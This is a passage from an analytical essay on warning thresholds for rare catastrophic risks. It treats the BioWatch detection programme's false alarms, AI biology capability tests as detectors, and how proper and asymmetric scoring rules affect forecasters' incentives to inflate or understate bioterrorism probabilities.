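In the last row, the team sets its criterion as if 10 percent of cases were real threats and also applies the loss ratio of 100. Compared with the second row, it catches about 14 more threats and raises about 4,170 more false alarms, or roughly 290 for each extra threat caught. Because a miss is only 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the added false alarms outweigh the added catches, and the average loss nearly doubles. Better evidence helps far more, since raising d' from 2 to 3 catches more threats and cuts false alarms by more than half.

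McClelland suggests that the theory could help intelligence agencies explain to policymakers why warnings about rare events produce so many false alarms.

These calculations depend on the shape of the curves, especially with a strict criterion. The five false alarms in the first row come from the extreme tail of a bell curve, and real evidence may have a fatter tail. If innocent events looked very sinister ten times as often as the curve implies, there would be about 48 false alarms, and only one warning in six would be true.

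### The BioWatch programme

In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people in the United States and killed five of them. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up BioWatch in 2003 to detect airborne biological attacks. The most detailed public account of its alarms is *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements* (2015), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

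At the time of the review, about 600 collectors in more than 30 areas drew air through filters. Staff gathered the filters by hand, and laboratories tested them for the DNA of a short list of dangerous agents. If a screening test was positive, the laboratory ran several more, and if those were positive too, it declared a "BioWatch Actionable Result". The process took 12 to 36 hours. BioWatch can therefore detect an attack only after a release, but it may do so before people develop symptoms, when treatment could still save many of them.

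From 2003 to 2014 the programme declared 149 of these results, and GAO reports that none was linked to an attack or a threat to public health. The annual number varied from 4 in 2005 to 31 in 2007, with none in 2013 or 2014.

The false-alarm rate per filter was nevertheless very low. If 600 collectors had each produced one filter a day for 12 years, laboratories would have tested about 2.6 million filters and raised one alarm for every 18,000 or so. These figures are rough because the number of collectors changed over the period. Still, every alarm was false, because no known attack of the kind BioWatch looks for took place. The record therefore contains no hits or known misses, so nobody can calculate a hit rate or d' from it.

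It is less clear whether the laboratory tests were wrong. Most of the alarms came from tests for one bacterium, and GAO found that scientists attributed these to a harmless relative that lives naturally in the environment. Scientists had no reason to check how common it was before BioWatch. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention called the alarms false positives, while DHS, in its reply to GAO, claimed "proven operational success" in detecting airborne organisms of public concern. Detecting a harmless member of a family of bacteria is a correct result if the test is meant to detect the whole family, but it is a false alarm if the test is used to warn of an attack.

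#### Changing the criterion and changing the test

DHS took several steps that could explain why the alarms stopped. In August 2011 it adopted a stricter criterion for counting a laboratory test as positive. A stricter criterion generally lowers both the chance of a false positive and the chance of detecting a real agent, which is a move along the ROC curve. Over the following 16 months DHS introduced new tests for different genetic signatures, including some designed to distinguish the harmful bacteria from their harmless relatives. If the new tests work as intended, they improve the curve itself. In 2008 the programme had also stopped testing for one agent that had caused some of the alarms, after health officials moved it to a lower threat category.

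A detector can raise fewer alarms because it is better at telling threats from background or because it requires stronger evidence, and the second change makes misses more likely. The fall in alarms does not show which change was responsible. GAO considered the decline consistent with more specific tests, but noted large unexplained swings in earlier years and did not analyse the cause. To identify the cause, DHS would need to know how often the revised system detects a real release.

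Department of Homeland Security (DHS) officials said BioWatch, the department's system for detecting airborne pathogens, could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but they had never specified how sensitive the equipment had to be to do so. DHS could not test the system by releasing a live pathogen over a city, so it relied on chamber tests, harmless substitutes and computer models. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that no study had combined the test results with the models to estimate how reliably BioWatch would detect an attack of a given size. GAO recommended that DHS not upgrade the system until it had established what the existing one could do. DHS accepted the recommendations but disputed some of the findings behind them.

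Without a hit rate, it is also hard to say whether BioWatch is worth its cost, which was nearly $87 million in fiscal year 2015. At about $8 million per life, the value used in Righetti's figures, the programme would have to save about ten lives a year on average to justify that cost. If an attack of the kind it can detect had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the programme would have to save about 1,000 lives per attack. To judge whether it meets that standard, officials would need to know how likely the system is to detect the attack and how many people they could treat in time.

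#### What officials do with an alarm

Under the procedure GAO describes, after a positive BioWatch result, a local committee of public health officials, emergency responders and others assesses the situation with DHS and decides whether the public is in danger. The participants also hold a national conference call. Releasing medicine from stockpiles is a separate decision outside BioWatch's control, so a positive result does not automatically trigger mass treatment.

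The procedure makes sense if most alarms are false. A conference call and further tests require few resources, so a small rise in the probability of an attack is enough to justify them, while distributing medicine to a whole city requires much stronger evidence. But checking also uses up some of the early warning that BioWatch is meant to provide. According to the National Academies, GAO's study did not evaluate how officials decide to declare an alarm, so it does not settle whether they set the criterion at the right level.

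Timothy Persons, GAO's chief scientist, said that health and safety authorities needed assurance that the system was "not crying wolf", according to MPR News' *U.S. bioterrorism detection program is unreliable, report finds* (2015). He said that DHS could not credibly give them that assurance. A high share of false alarms would not by itself show that the system was useless, since even the best criterion in the example above produces 19 false alarms for each true one. The more serious problem is that officials who do not know the hit rate cannot work out how much an alarm should raise their estimate of the probability of an attack, or how much the lack of an alarm should lower it.

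*Biological Threat Detection and Response Challenges Remain for BioWatch* (2021), an audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General, found gaps in the programme's geographical coverage, sample collection and range of detectable agents. BioWatch would miss an attack that fell into one of these gaps wherever the laboratories set their criterion. This is another reason to be cautious about treating the absence of an alarm as evidence that no attack has occurred. The office responsible for BioWatch accepted all four of the audit's recommendations.

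#### Attempts to replace it

DHS cancelled one automated successor to BioWatch in 2014. By 2019 it was installing another, BioDetection 21, which an official hoped would replace BioWatch "within the next couple of years", according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). The new system was meant to shorten the time between a release and an alarm by monitoring the air continuously with sensors and using an algorithm to check for unusual readings.

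Faster sensors can be worse at telling a threat from its background. GAO's *DHS Exploring New Methods to Replace BioWatch* (2021) found that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce signals in the same range as a biological agent, which increases false alarms. DHS expected an algorithm to reduce the problem, but nobody had used one for this purpose in a city, and GAO judged that it was too early to tell whether the algorithm would work. A biodefence commission expected about one false alarm per location per day, according to Defense Daily.

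At one false alarm a day, a site attacked once in 100 years would have about 36,500 false alarms for each real one. The alarms could still be useful if each only started a cheap automatic test, but they could not justify evacuating a station.

BioWatch is still operating. DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics* reports that it ran around the clock in 32 metropolitan areas in 2025. According to AFCEA, an association for defence communications professionals, the White House's budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 would continue to fund it. The previous year's proposal would have dissolved BioWatch's parent office and moved the office's programmes elsewhere in DHS.

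DHS is also looking for better detectors. In September 2026 it opened a prize competition for algorithms that detect and identify biological threats (Camden, *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection*, 2026). That month, a senior official promised "large investments" in biological surveillance (FedScoop, *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*, 2026). If the new algorithms better distinguish an attack from ordinary background, DHS could catch more attacks without accepting more false alarms.

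### What an AI capability test detects

A developer can also use a test of an AI model's biology knowledge as a detector, treating a score above some pass mark as an alarm. The pass mark is a response criterion, and it is reasonable to set it low if missing a dangerous model would be very harmful. But the meaning of an alarm depends on what the test is supposed to detect.

Whether o3's result on the virology test in the first expert survey was a hit or a false alarm depends on how the signal is defined. If the signal is the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments as well as leading virologists, the result was a hit, at least to the extent that the questions measure that ability. If the signal is real help to novices in a laboratory, the result might have been a false alarm, because Active Site's trial found no clear benefit from LLMs. But that trial is weak evidence, because so few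 people in either group completed the tasks that it could have missed a modest benefit. It also provides little evidence about whether LLMs help people who already have training.

A third possible signal is an attack itself, which a capability test detects only very indirectly. Even if a test showed with certainty that AI had given graduates the two kinds of help in Righetti's scenario, his model would still give a 99 percent chance of no lone-wolf epidemic that year. An adviser who treats a high test score as a warning of an attack skips the steps in between, including someone deciding to attempt one.

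Researchers would need models known to give novices substantial help to measure a test's hit rate, and models known not to in order to measure its false-alarm rate. Wixted explains why both groups are necessary with the example of someone who says "old" to all 25 faces they have studied. That person gets a perfect score but might say "old" to any face. Likewise, a test that flags every dangerous model is useful only if it does not also flag most of the harmless ones.

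Building those two groups would be expensive, because each model would have to go through something like Active Site's eight-week trial to determine whether it helps novices. One trial with an uncertain result is far too little to estimate either rate, so probably no one has properly measured the hit and false-alarm rates of current tests against help in a real laboratory. A developer could instead compare a written test with a cheaper practical exercise, but would then need evidence that success in the exercise carries over to the laboratory.

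The meaning of a test result would also change over time, even if the test's detection and false-alarm rates were known. Suppose a hypothetical test catches 84 percent of the models that give novices real help and wrongly flags 16 percent of the others. If 5 percent of new models give such help, about 22 percent of the alarms are true. If half of them do, 84 percent are true. AI models are improving quickly, so a test that raised mostly false alarms in one year could raise mostly true ones a few years later, even if its questions and pass mark stayed the same.

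A developer can add safeguards when a model passes the test without claiming that the model is probably dangerous, just as the team in the example could rightly warn at 5 percent. It should report the pass mark and why it chose it. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether the developer acted on strong evidence or had decided that weak evidence was enough.

### Scoring analysts by their sensitivity

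McClelland proposes applying the theory to the people who issue warnings. Intelligence analysts would give a probability or a yes-or-no prediction for the events they study. Separate researchers would later check what happened and score the analysts, or more likely whole teams, by d' or by the area under the ROC curve. That area is the chance that an analyst gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that did not. It is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who ranks every case correctly.

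Scoring by d' avoids the penalty that scoring by the percentage of correct calls would impose on a team that warns readily. If 1 percent of cases are real threats, a team that never warns is right 99 percent of the time, while the team in the worked example is right only 84 percent of the time once it adopts the best criterion for a loss ratio of 100. Using d' would also help an agency tell whether a new method had improved its analysts' judgement or only shifted their criterion, as McClelland suspects happens after a well-publicised failure.

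He cites evidence from other fields that keeping score can improve performance. In a Dutch study, weather forecasters who began giving probabilities tended to set them too high. Researchers showed them their results at the start of the second year, and they were markedly more accurate by the end of it. But weather forecasters learn within a day or so whether they were right, while a forecast about bioterrorism may take years to resolve and will usually resolve the same way.

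Agencies would also need to persuade analysts to make checkable predictions. McClelland found that unclassified US intelligence estimates seldom used the agencies' agreed terms for probability and used words like "could" much more often. A statement that terrorists could obtain a pathogen is compatible with almost any outcome, so nobody can score it as a hit or a false alarm.

Even with enough forecasts, neither d' nor the area under the ROC curve would reveal whether analysts were inflating their estimates. Suppose an analyst believes that three threats have probabilities of 1, 2 and 4 percent, but reports 10, 20 and 40 percent. The order of the threats is the same, so the area under her ROC curve does not change. Her d' would not change either if researchers calculated it from the whole curve. To detect the inflation, they would have to compare her stated probabilities with how often the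 events occurred.

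## What scoring rules reward when misses cost more

To compare stated probabilities with events, an agency needs a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. Forecasters who know the formula may adjust their answers to improve their scores. Under a proper scoring rule they have no reason to, because a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. But if the agency simply increases the penalty for missed attacks, the rule becomes improper, and forecasters can improve their expected scores by overstating the probability of an attack.

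### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community began sponsoring in 2011 used the Brier score as its official metric, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of probability q therefore scores (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

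If she believes the probability is p, her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Multiplying out the brackets gives p − 2pq + q², which equals

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her choice of q affects only the squared term, which is smallest when q = p, so she does best by stating her belief. The adviser who believes the probability is 1 percent expects a score of 0.0099 if she writes 1 percent and 0.0180 if she writes 10 percent.

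The logarithmic score is −ln(q) if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Its expected value changes with q at the rate −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p, so this rule is proper too. It differs from the Brier score mainly at small probabilities. If an attack happens, forecasters who had said 1 percent and 0.01 percent get nearly equal Brier scores of 0.980 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2.

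If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it zero probability receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. Decision Science News reports that the decision theorist Robert Winkler avoided this in 1971 by scoring any probability below 0.1 percent as 0.1 percent. That floor would be awkward for bioterrorism, where some published estimates are already about 0.1 percent. If an attack came, a forecaster who had said one in a million would get the same penalty as one who had said one in a thousand.

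Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, describe logarithmic scoring as "extremely punitive toward missing tiny-probability events." Even so, if the chance of an attack is 1 percent, the adviser will score worse on average by playing safe and reporting 2 percent. The higher number reduces her penalty by 0.69 points in the 1 case in 100 where an attack happens, or about 0.007 averaged over all 100 cases. But it slightly increases her penalty in the other 99, which adds about 0.010 to the average.

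### Charging more for missed events

Now suppose the agency multiplies the Brier score by λ whenever the event happens, because a miss costs more than a false alarm. The forecaster's expected loss becomes

λp(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Its slope is −2λp(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q, and setting that to zero gives the best report:

q = λp / (λp + 1 − p).

Dividing q by 1 − q gives λp/(1 − p), so the odds implied by the best report are the forecaster's believed odds multiplied by λ. The table shows the effect on some of the estimates discussed earlier, in percent.

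| Belief | Best report, λ = 11 | Best report, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.6 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 23 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 14 | 60 |
| 10 | 55 | 92 |

With λ equal to the loss ratio of 100, the adviser minimizes her expected loss by reporting her 1 percent estimate as about 50 percent. Her expected loss would be 0.98 if she reported 1 percent and 0.50 if she reported 50 percent. With a λ of 11, her best answer would be 10 percent, the number she was tempted to write.

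Switching to the logarithmic score does not help, because any proper rule rewards reporting the inflated figure once its loss is multiplied by λ when the event happens. Dividing the expected loss of a forecaster who believes p by λp + 1 − p gives the expected loss, under the original rule, of someone who believes λp/(λp + 1 − p). The divisor doesn't depend on the report q, so both people have the same best report. Since the original rule is proper, that report is the second person's belief, λp/(λp + 1 − p).

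A reader who knew λ could divide the reported odds by it to recover the forecaster's belief, and the same algebra links inflated odds to lowered thresholds. But the conversion works only if the forecaster followed the formula exactly, and a minister who sees "50 percent" in a memo is unlikely to try it. An agency can create the incentive without writing λ into its rules, because officials whose superiors blame them far more for misses than for false alarms face much the same penalty.

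### Putting the stakes into the decision

The factor λ makes the rule improper because λ depends on whether the event happened. An agency can instead base its weights on the decisions the forecast is meant to inform.

Suppose a minister takes a precaution whenever the forecaster's stated probability exceeds a threshold t. The agency penalizes the forecaster by 1 − t if an attack comes and the minister has not acted, and by t if he has acted and no attack comes. These penalties have the same ratio as the costs of a miss and a false alarm when t is the minister's correct threshold. The forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting a probability on the same side of t as her belief, so she gains nothing by inflating it.

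The agency can add up these charges over many thresholds, giving each a weight w(t). If an attack happens, the forecaster pays at every threshold above her report, and if none happens, she pays at every threshold below it. Her total charge is

- ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, from q to 1, if there is an attack;
- ∫ t w(t) dt, from 0 to q, if there is none.

An honest forecast has the lowest expected charge at each threshold, so it also has the lowest expected total. If every threshold has a weight of 2, the total is the Brier score, which is (1 − q)² if an attack happens and q² if it doesn't. Weighting each threshold t by 1/[t(1 − t)] gives the logarithmic score.

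Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, introduced a method of comparing forecasters that covers all proper scoring rules and all simple choices between two actions. A proper rule can therefore be read as a weighted mixture of threshold decisions. An agency that cares most about rare disasters can put more weight on low thresholds, which makes accuracy near those thresholds count for more without rewarding exaggeration.

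The Brier score penalizes an error of a given size equally at every probability. If the adviser believes 1 percent but writes 0.1 percent, her expected score worsens by 0.000081, the same amount as if she believed 50 percent and wrote 50.9 percent. Yet a tenfold understatement of the risk of an epidemic could change several decisions, while the error at 50 percent would change very few. The logarithmic score penalizes the understatement at 1 percent nearly 90 times as much as the error at 50 percent. *Scoring Rules*, a chapter of an online forecasting text, notes that this sensitivity at small probabilities could be good or bad, depending on what one wants to reward.

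Suppose the agency scores the adviser only by the losses from decisions on the three precautions, whose thresholds are 0.2, 0.99 and 5 percent. If she believes 1 percent but writes 10 percent, ministers also restrict research, and the expected net loss of 8 units counts against her. If she writes 4 percent, ministers make the same decisions as at 1 percent and her score doesn't change. A rule built on a few thresholds therefore never rewards an inflated estimate, but it may not penalize one either. To get an exact number from her, the agency has to spread the weight over the whole range in which her belief might fall.

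### Asymmetric rules that stay proper

In *Evaluating Probabilities*, Winkler (1994) built a family of asymmetric proper scoring rules. He called the existing rules symmetric because a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects her worst score when the probability is one-half. Symmetry in this sense is separate from whether misses and false alarms cost the same. Winkler wanted scores that measured skill better and were easier to compare between situations. Where rain is rare, for example, a forecaster can get a good Brier score just by always giving it a low probability. He applied one of his rules to a large set of rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service.

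One can build a quadratic rule of this kind around any baseline probability c. A forecaster who states the baseline scores zero. Otherwise, her score is the baseline's Brier score minus hers, divided by (1 − c)² if her forecast is above the baseline and by c² if it is below. Higher scores are better under this rule. The scores below use the surveyed experts' 0.3 percent as the baseline.

| Stated probability | Score if an attack happens | Score if none happens |
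|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | −444 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 percent | 0 | 0 |
| 1 percent | 0.014 | −0.00009 |
| 10 percent | 0.19 | −0.010 |

A forecaster who goes below the baseline loses 444 points if an attack occurs, while one who goes above it loses almost nothing if no attack occurs. Even so, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.1 percent and the adviser, who believes it is 1 percent, both do best by reporting what they believe. The forecaster expects to gain 0.44 points by reporting 0.1 percent and to lose slightly by reporting 1 percent. The adviser expects a tiny gain from reporting 1 percent and a loss of about 0.008 points from reporting 10 percent.

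The same approach extends to forecasts of a quantity, such as the number of deaths in an epidemic. The continuous ranked probability (CRP) score applies the Brier score to the stated probability that the toll will be at most x, for every possible number x, and adds up the results. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, explain that this score remains proper when some values of x are given more weight, whereas the simplest ways of weighting the logarithmic score make it improper. Meteorologists use the weighted version for forecasts of high-impact events. An agency could likewise put most of the weight on tolls above 100,000, as long as it fixed the weights before it knew the toll.

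### Unequal penalties in familiar rules

Buchweitz and colleagues' main result is that many commonly used proper scoring rules already penalise some errors more than others. They compare a forecast that overstates the spread of possible outcomes by some factor with one that understates it by the same factor. Under the CRP score, the forecast that is too wide has the worse expected score, whatever the shape of the distribution. Under the quadratic score, a counterpart of the Brier score for continuous quantities, the forecast that is too narrow always does worse.

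Whether the logarithmic score penalises overestimates or underestimates more depends on the family of distributions. With a normal distribution, it penalises a spread that is too narrow more than one that is too wide. With a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, it penalises overestimating the rate by a given factor more than underestimating it by the same factor. If a forecast has the right shape and spread but is too high or too low, the CRP and quadratic scores penalise both errors equally, and so does the logarithmic score if the distribution is symmetric.

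The choice of scoring rule can change which forecasters rank highest. Buchweitz and colleagues rescored ten leading forecasters in the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of weekly deaths in US states. On average, the four whose forecasts had the widest spread ranked two places higher under the logarithmic score than under the CRP score, while the four with the narrowest spread ranked 1.75 places lower.

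The correct distribution still has the best expected score under each of these rules, so forecasters can't expect to score better by reporting something they don't believe. The asymmetry only determines which of two wrong forecasts scores better. It comes from the mathematics of the rule and is unrelated to the harm an attack would cause.

For rare events, the scoring rule may even penalize overestimates more than underestimates. If the true probability of an attack is 1 percent, a tenfold overestimate (10 percent) worsens the expected logarithmic score by 0.071, about five times as much as a tenfold underestimate (0.1 percent), which worsens it by 0.014. The order reverses for errors of half a percentage point, where a forecast of 0.5 percent worsens the score about twice as much as one of 1.5 percent. Anyone who claims that a rule penalizes overestimates more therefore has to say how they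 measure the size of an error.

Buchweitz and colleagues describe one situation in which a forecaster gains by hedging, which means departing from her opinion in case it is wrong. She knows exactly how a quantity was distributed in the past but suspects that its spread will change, and she thinks the spread is as likely to grow by any given factor as to shrink by it. They show that she can generally expect a better score if she forecasts a spread somewhat different from the past one. For an exponential distribution, she gains by widening the spread under the CRP or logarithmic score and by narrowing it under the quadratic score.

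This is a weakness in the usual claim that proper rules guarantee honest forecasts, because many forecasts come from models fitted to past data and do not reflect anyone's full beliefs. But the forecaster in this example doesn't believe that the future will look like the past. As Buchweitz and colleagues note, if she knew how likely each possible future distribution was, her best forecast would average over them. For a yes-or-no event, that average is a single probability, so the adviser can report it. It may be higher than her first guess, but only because she is uncertain, and a more harmful attack would not raise it further.

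### Experts who made "the right mistake"

Forecasters sometimes defend wrong forecasts by appealing to the stakes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock encountered this defence in a study that ran for almost 20 years and became his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked experts to assign probabilities to three possible outcomes of a political or economic question, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and later scored their answers. He found that "foxes", who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything.

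Many experts who had been wrong did not accept that their judgement was at fault. One of their replies was "It was the right mistake to make under the circumstances" (Long Now Foundation, 2007, summarising a talk by Tetlock). An expert who wrongly predicted a disaster could say that he preferred a false alarm to a miss, and that a scoring rule that treated both errors alike was unfair.

Tetlock tested the defence by adjusting the scores for the experts' values, in effect penalizing them less for the kind of error they preferred to make. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that none of the adjustments closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes. LeCompte reports the same result in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, and suggests a reason for it. Extreme pessimists overestimated the chance of change for the worse, but extreme optimists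 overestimated the chance of change for the better, which fear of missing a disaster cannot explain. Both groups pulled down the hedgehogs' average.

Tetlock could safely reweight the errors because the experts had already given their forecasts. The λ formula implies that if he had announced the adjustment in advance, the experts would have had a reason to inflate the probabilities of the outcomes they most feared missing. An agency that wants to allow for its analysts' values could ask them to record a loss ratio when they forecast, separately from the probability. An analyst who later claims to have made "the right mistake" would then have to show that the ratio she gave accounts for the size of her error.

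The result is limited evidence about bioterrorism because Tetlock's questions mostly concerned ordinary political and economic change. A forecaster who is careful about elections might still inflate a catastrophic risk. But LeCompte also notes that experts in the study overpredicted rare events, more than educated people working outside their own field did. That is at least a reason to check whether a specialist's high estimate reflects her evidence.

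### Events that may not happen for decades

A proper scoring rule gives the adviser the right incentive in theory, but the agency may wait a very long time before it can tell from the scores whose estimates are better. Suppose the true risk is 1 percent a year. If she says 1 percent and a colleague says 10 percent, it will take about 42 years on average for their logarithmic scores to favour her by odds of 20 to 1. If the colleague says 0.3 percent, it will take about 590 years. Yet ministers with the loss ratio of 100 would buy the stockpile at 1 percent and refuse it at 0.3 percent.

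Short contests can also reward the wrong forecasters. If the risk of an attack is 1 percent a year, there is a 90 percent chance that ten years will pass without one. If they do, a forecaster who said zero every year would beat the adviser under both the Brier and the logarithmic score. If the agency gives a prize or a promotion to whoever ranks first after ten years, it encourages forecasters to understate the risk, even though its scoring rule is proper. It could avoid this by paying each forecaster according to her own score, regardless of rank.

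Tetlock, Lu and Mellers discuss the problem in a reply to Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, who reject forecasting tournaments as a way to assess extreme risks. In the intelligence tournament, superforecasters and the methods built around them achieved average Brier scores 25 to 70 percent lower than several rival groups on more than 400 questions. But the organisers had chosen questions whose outcomes they considered between 10 and 90 percent likely. Tetlock and colleagues accept that their methods should help less and less as events become rarer, and say that nobody knows at what point they stop helping. For the surveys of AI-enabled biorisk, a superforecaster's record on tournament questions is therefore only indirect evidence that she can tell 0.3 percent from 1 percent.

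They also argue that Taleb's side needs probabilities too. Governments cannot afford to prepare for every disaster someone can describe, so people who want to act on extreme risks must judge some of them too unlikely to prepare for. If they make that judgement without stating a number, nobody can check it.

One partial remedy is to score forecasts of precursors, events that would precede an attack or make one more likely and that resolve within a year or two. The biorisk surveys have already produced two examples. Most participants in the first survey understated the danger by expecting AI to pass the virology test later than it did, while the median forecaster in the second overstated it by expecting novices with LLMs to do better than they did. A general habit of inflating risk does not easily explain errors in opposite directions, although the two surveys used different people.

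A good record of forecasting precursors might also help the adviser who expects ministers to dismiss her 1 percent estimate. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if warning signs in intelligence briefings had raised his probability of a pandemic from 1 to 10 percent. They also ask whether he would have been more likely to act if he had seen the briefers' track records. But a good record of forecasting laboratory trials would not stop the adviser from inflating her estimate of the share of capable people who would attempt an attack.

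Conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an attack if some stated condition holds, can be checked for consistency without waiting to see whether an attack happens. Suppose the adviser says there is a 40 percent chance that AI will reach a certain ability, and puts the annual risk at 1.5 percent if it does and 0.2 percent if it doesn't. Her overall estimate should then be 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.72 percent. If she writes 10 percent in the summary of her memo, a colleague can see that her figures are inconsistent. But she could inflate all of them consistently, and the agency can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. The most useful forecast for ministers is the risk "if we take no precautions", which the agency can't score if they follow her advice and take precautions.

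Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait for an outcome. Each forecaster predicts the median answer of another panel of skilled forecasters, and the organisers score her on how close she comes. If she expects the other panel to think carefully and answer honestly, her best guide to its median is her own careful estimate. But the method rewards agreement, so a forecaster with evidence that the others lack may score better by ignoring that evidence. And if each panel expects the other to exaggerate because an attack would be so terrible, both can answer 10 percent and score almost perfectly even if the risk is closer to 1 percent.

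## Reporting one number when the probability is itself uncertain

A scoring rule takes one number from each forecaster, but an adviser may have a range in mind. Righetti puts the present annual risk of a lone-wolf epidemic at 0.15 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 0.02 to 1.4 percent. An adviser who accepts his model and has to give ministers a single figure might wonder whether to pick a high one, since a miss would do much more harm than a false alarm. Statisticians have an argument for picking high, which works well for some quantities but not for the probability of an attack.

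### Ordering vaccine

Suppose an official has to order vaccine before an outbreak. She expects people to need 1 million doses, and her uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200,000. Each unused dose does 1 unit of harm, and each missing dose does 100. She should keep adding doses as long as the chance that someone will need the next one is above 1 in 101, the same threshold as for the precautions discussed earlier. She should therefore order about 1.47 million doses, the 99th percentile of demand.

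She deliberately biases her order by requesting more doses than she expects to need. The size of the bias depends on how uncertain she is. If the standard deviation were 400,000, she should order about 1.93 million doses, even though she expects the same demand. In *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (1997), Christoffersen and Diebold show more generally that when errors in one direction do more harm, the best single forecast is biased by an amount that depends on the spread and shape of the distribution. The econometrician Arnold Zellner had applied asymmetric losses to Bayesian estimates in 1986.

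The official's estimate of demand is still unbiased. She would tell a colleague that people would need 1 million doses on average, but that the right number to buy is 1.47 million. She would be making a mistake only if she labeled the 1.47 million "expected demand".

An adviser could treat the annual risk of an attack in the same way, as an unknown quantity to estimate under asymmetric loss. With a loss ratio of 100 she would again report the 99th percentile, which for Righetti's distribution is roughly 3 percent, or 20 times his central figure. But the comparison with vaccine fails, because spare and missing doses do harm directly, while an error in a reported probability does harm only through what ministers decide. They will already weigh a miss at 100 times a false alarm when they decide, so her 3 percent would count the stakes twice. (The exception would be a rule that set the size of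 a stockpile mechanically from her figure. She would then be placing an order, whatever the form called it.)

### Is 0.15 percent a median or a mean?

The adviser may still have a good reason to report more than 0.15 percent. The median of a distribution is the value equally likely to be too high or too low, while the mean is the average weighted by probability. When a distribution has a long upper tail, the mean can be much higher than the median.

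Righetti doesn't say in his summary whether 0.15 percent is a mean or a median, but the evidence points to a median. He describes the matching figure for deaths, about 2,000 a year, as a median, and says his reviewers arrived at similar medians. The interval he gives is also consistent with a median. Righetti often assumes lognormal distributions for his inputs, meaning that the logarithm of each quantity follows a bell curve. The median of a lognormal distribution is the square root of the product of the two ends of the interval, which here is about 0.17 percent. If 0.15 percent were the mean of a lognormal distribution this wide, the upper end of the interval would be near 0.5 percent instead of 1.4 percent.

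The mean of a lognormal distribution is

median × exp(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The 5th and 95th percentiles of a bell curve are 3.29 standard deviations apart, so σ is ln(1.4/0.02)/3.29, or about 1.29. The mean is then 0.15 × 2.3, or about 0.35 percent. This is an illustration, because Righetti doesn't report a mean for this figure and the output of his model need not be exactly lognormal. The same formula does work on one of his intermediate results, the number of people in the United States who would attempt an epidemic attack in a year by one method of estimating it. He gives a median of 0.1 and a 90 percent interval of 0.0056 to 1.7, from which the formula predicts a mean of 0.45. His own simulated mean is 0.46.

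### Why a single decision needs the mean

An adviser might think there is a 90 percent chance that the annual risk is 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 3 percent. Her median is 0.1 percent. If she held this view of 10,000 separate threats, she should expect 9 attacks a year from the 9,000 low-risk ones and 30 from the 1,000 high-risk ones. The total is 39 in 10,000, or 0.39 percent, which is her mean. The mean is the only figure that would be calibrated, and the one at which she should consider a bet fair.

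The expected loss gives the same answer. With a loss ratio of 100, doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.1 units if the risk is low and 3 units if it is high. Weighting these by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.39 units, the same as for a known risk of 0.39 percent. The loss from doing nothing rises in proportion to the risk, so only the average risk matters for a single decision made now. Reporting the mean instead of the median therefore gives a higher number without exaggerating the risk, and the loss ratio plays no part in calculating that mean.

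The table repeats the illustration for Righetti's reviewers and for his AI scenario, in which AI gives graduates the two kinds of help described earlier. All figures are annual percentages.

| Estimate | Median | 90 percent interval | Mean if lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, at present | 0.15 | 0.02–1.4 | 0.35 |
| Reviewers, at present | 0.1 | 0.01–1 | 0.27 |
| Righetti, AI scenario | 1.05 | 0.15–12.75 | 2.6 |
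| Reviewers, AI scenario | 0.6 | 0.1–3.3 | 1.1 |

The difference can change what ministers should do. The small monitoring team has an invented threshold of 0.2 percent, so it isn't worth its cost at a probability of 0.15 percent but is at 0.35 percent. In the AI scenario, the reviewers' median is below the 0.99 percent threshold for the stockpile, but their mean is just above it.

An adviser who reports the 95th percentile, 1.4 percent, as her estimate gives a figure four times her mean of 0.35 percent, and she believes there are 19 chances in 20 that the risk is lower. Ministers would buy the stockpile, even though her mean is well below the threshold for buying it. In the AI scenario, a reported 12.75 percent would also lead them to impose broad restrictions on research, which have a threshold of 5 percent, although the mean is only 2.6 percent. She can honestly give 1.4 percent as the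 upper end of an interval, but "the risk is up to 1.4 percent a year" is harder to defend, since many readers will remember only the number.

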